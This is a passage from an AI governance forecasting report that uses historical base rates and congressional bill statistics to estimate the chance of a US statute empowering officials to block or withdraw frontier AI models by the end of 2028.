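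History can be useful without predicting anything. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where 12 participants read about earlier technologies and then imagined how society might reach a good future with AI by 2045. The organisers thought the history made the discussion more imaginative and more realistic, but they did not design the workshop to measure this.

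The most serious objection to such forecasts is that AI moves faster and reaches further than any of the older technologies. Le and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every five to ten months. If that continued for the 25 months to the end of 2028, computing power would grow by a factor of between 6 and 32. Hatz notes that early studies drew analogies from the 1940s, when governments first faced the atomic bomb, while recent ones draw on the later inspection agencies and treaties. The most relevant analogy may therefore change faster than researchers can study it.

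The base rates describe how Congress acts, and Congress has not become faster. The speed of AI development matters mainly because it could bring a serious accident sooner than the older cases suggest. AI's breadth is easier to deal with, because each forecast can cover one kind of AI, one country and one date. Forecasts should be this narrow because there will probably be no single settlement for AI, just as there was none for recombinant DNA.

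### A worked forecast to the end of 2028

The example is a federal statute, enacted by 31 December 2028, that lets officials stop a company from releasing a frontier model or force it to withdraw one. The estimates were made for this report.

A temporary power counts, so the FRONTIER Act would qualify because of its emergency orders. These could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members unveiled in July 2026, would also qualify. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

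A law that only requires tests does not count. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on one such proposal, under which the government must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it, and the developer can release it if the evaluators miss a deadline. Export controls do not count either, although officials used them to stop two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

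The forecast starts from Nay's rate of about 4 per cent per bill, and the older cases happen to give a similar rate. Congress passed a safety law 22 years after the first deadly steamboat accident and 67 years after the first deadly car accident. Two laws in 89 years is a chance of a little over 4 per cent in any two-year Congress, which is almost exactly the period the forecast covers.

AI is not an average subject, however, because several bills already contain a blocking power and Senate leaders were negotiating another such bill in September. The Center for Effective Lawmaking found that 31 per cent of the Senate bills that got past committee in 2017–18 became law, 24 per cent on their own and 7 per cent as part of other laws. Existing bills lapse in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to start again. If there is an even chance that a bill with a blocking power gets past committee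 in the new Congress, the chance of a law is half of 31 per cent, or about 16 per cent.

An even chance seems fair. Senators from both parties want such a law, and companies that want preemption may accept it in exchange. But President Trump ruled out mandatory licensing in his June order and can veto bills throughout the period. The 31 per cent figure may be too high for such a contested subject, since many bills that get past committee are uncontroversial. It may also be too low, since Congress now folds more bills into larger packages.

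The factor table then distinguishes a future with another focusing event from one without. Eight of the fifteen decisions concerned technologies with many lawful users, as AI has. Four of those eight involved visible harm that people blamed on the technology or its maker. Officials gained the power to keep a machine out of service in two of these four, the steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852, and in none of the four decisions without such harm.

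None of the four cases without visible harm led to a blocking power, but four cases are too few to show that this can't happen. A standard correction adds to each group one imaginary case with a blocking power and one without, which gives rates of 3 in 6 with harm and 1 in 6 without it. By this estimate, a blocking power is about three times as likely when there is visible harm.

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that, by the spring of 2028, an AI system kills people or does enormous damage and the public blames its developer. That figure is little more than a guess. If *p* is the chance of a law without such an event, the chance with one is 3*p*, and the average has to equal the 15.5 per cent found above:

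0.6*p* + 0.4 × 3*p* = 15.5 per cent, so *p* is about 9 per cent and 3*p* about 26 per cent.

The low column assumes a 30 per cent chance of getting past committee and a 20 per cent chance of becoming law after that. The high column assumes 70 and 40 per cent.

| Chance of a US statute by the end of 2028 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without another focusing event | 3% | 9% | 16% |
| With one by spring 2028 | 10% | 26% | 47% |
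| Overall | 6% | 16% | 28% |

The result depends on several coding choices that another researcher could reasonably make differently. If the Hugging Face breach already counts as visible harm, the "with" row applies now. If the 1838 inspections were too weak to count as a blocking power, visible harm only doubles the chance, and the central figures become 11 and 22 per cent. Timing also matters. Congress could act quickly after the Moselle exploded because a bill was already under way. A disaster in October 2028, just before an election, would probably come too late.

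A law requiring official approval before every release is much less likely, perhaps 3 to 5 per cent. Of the eight decisions about technologies with many lawful users, only the Steamboat Act of 1852 imposed case-by-case licences.

The overall figure of 16 per cent is higher than Metaculus' 10 per cent, which is reasonable given the extra year and the breach. It is far below Manifold's 69 per cent for a somewhat broader kind of law before 2029. The 16 per cent forecast will have a Brier score of about 0.02 if no law passes and about 0.71 if one does. Neither result would show whether 16 per cent was right, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

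A forecaster can learn more by updating the estimate before the deadline. If a committee approves a bill with a blocking power, the estimate should rise to about 31 per cent, and further if the leaders of both chambers support the bill. If no such bill has passed committee by the spring of 2028 and no disaster has happened, the estimate should fall back to roughly its original 4 per cent.
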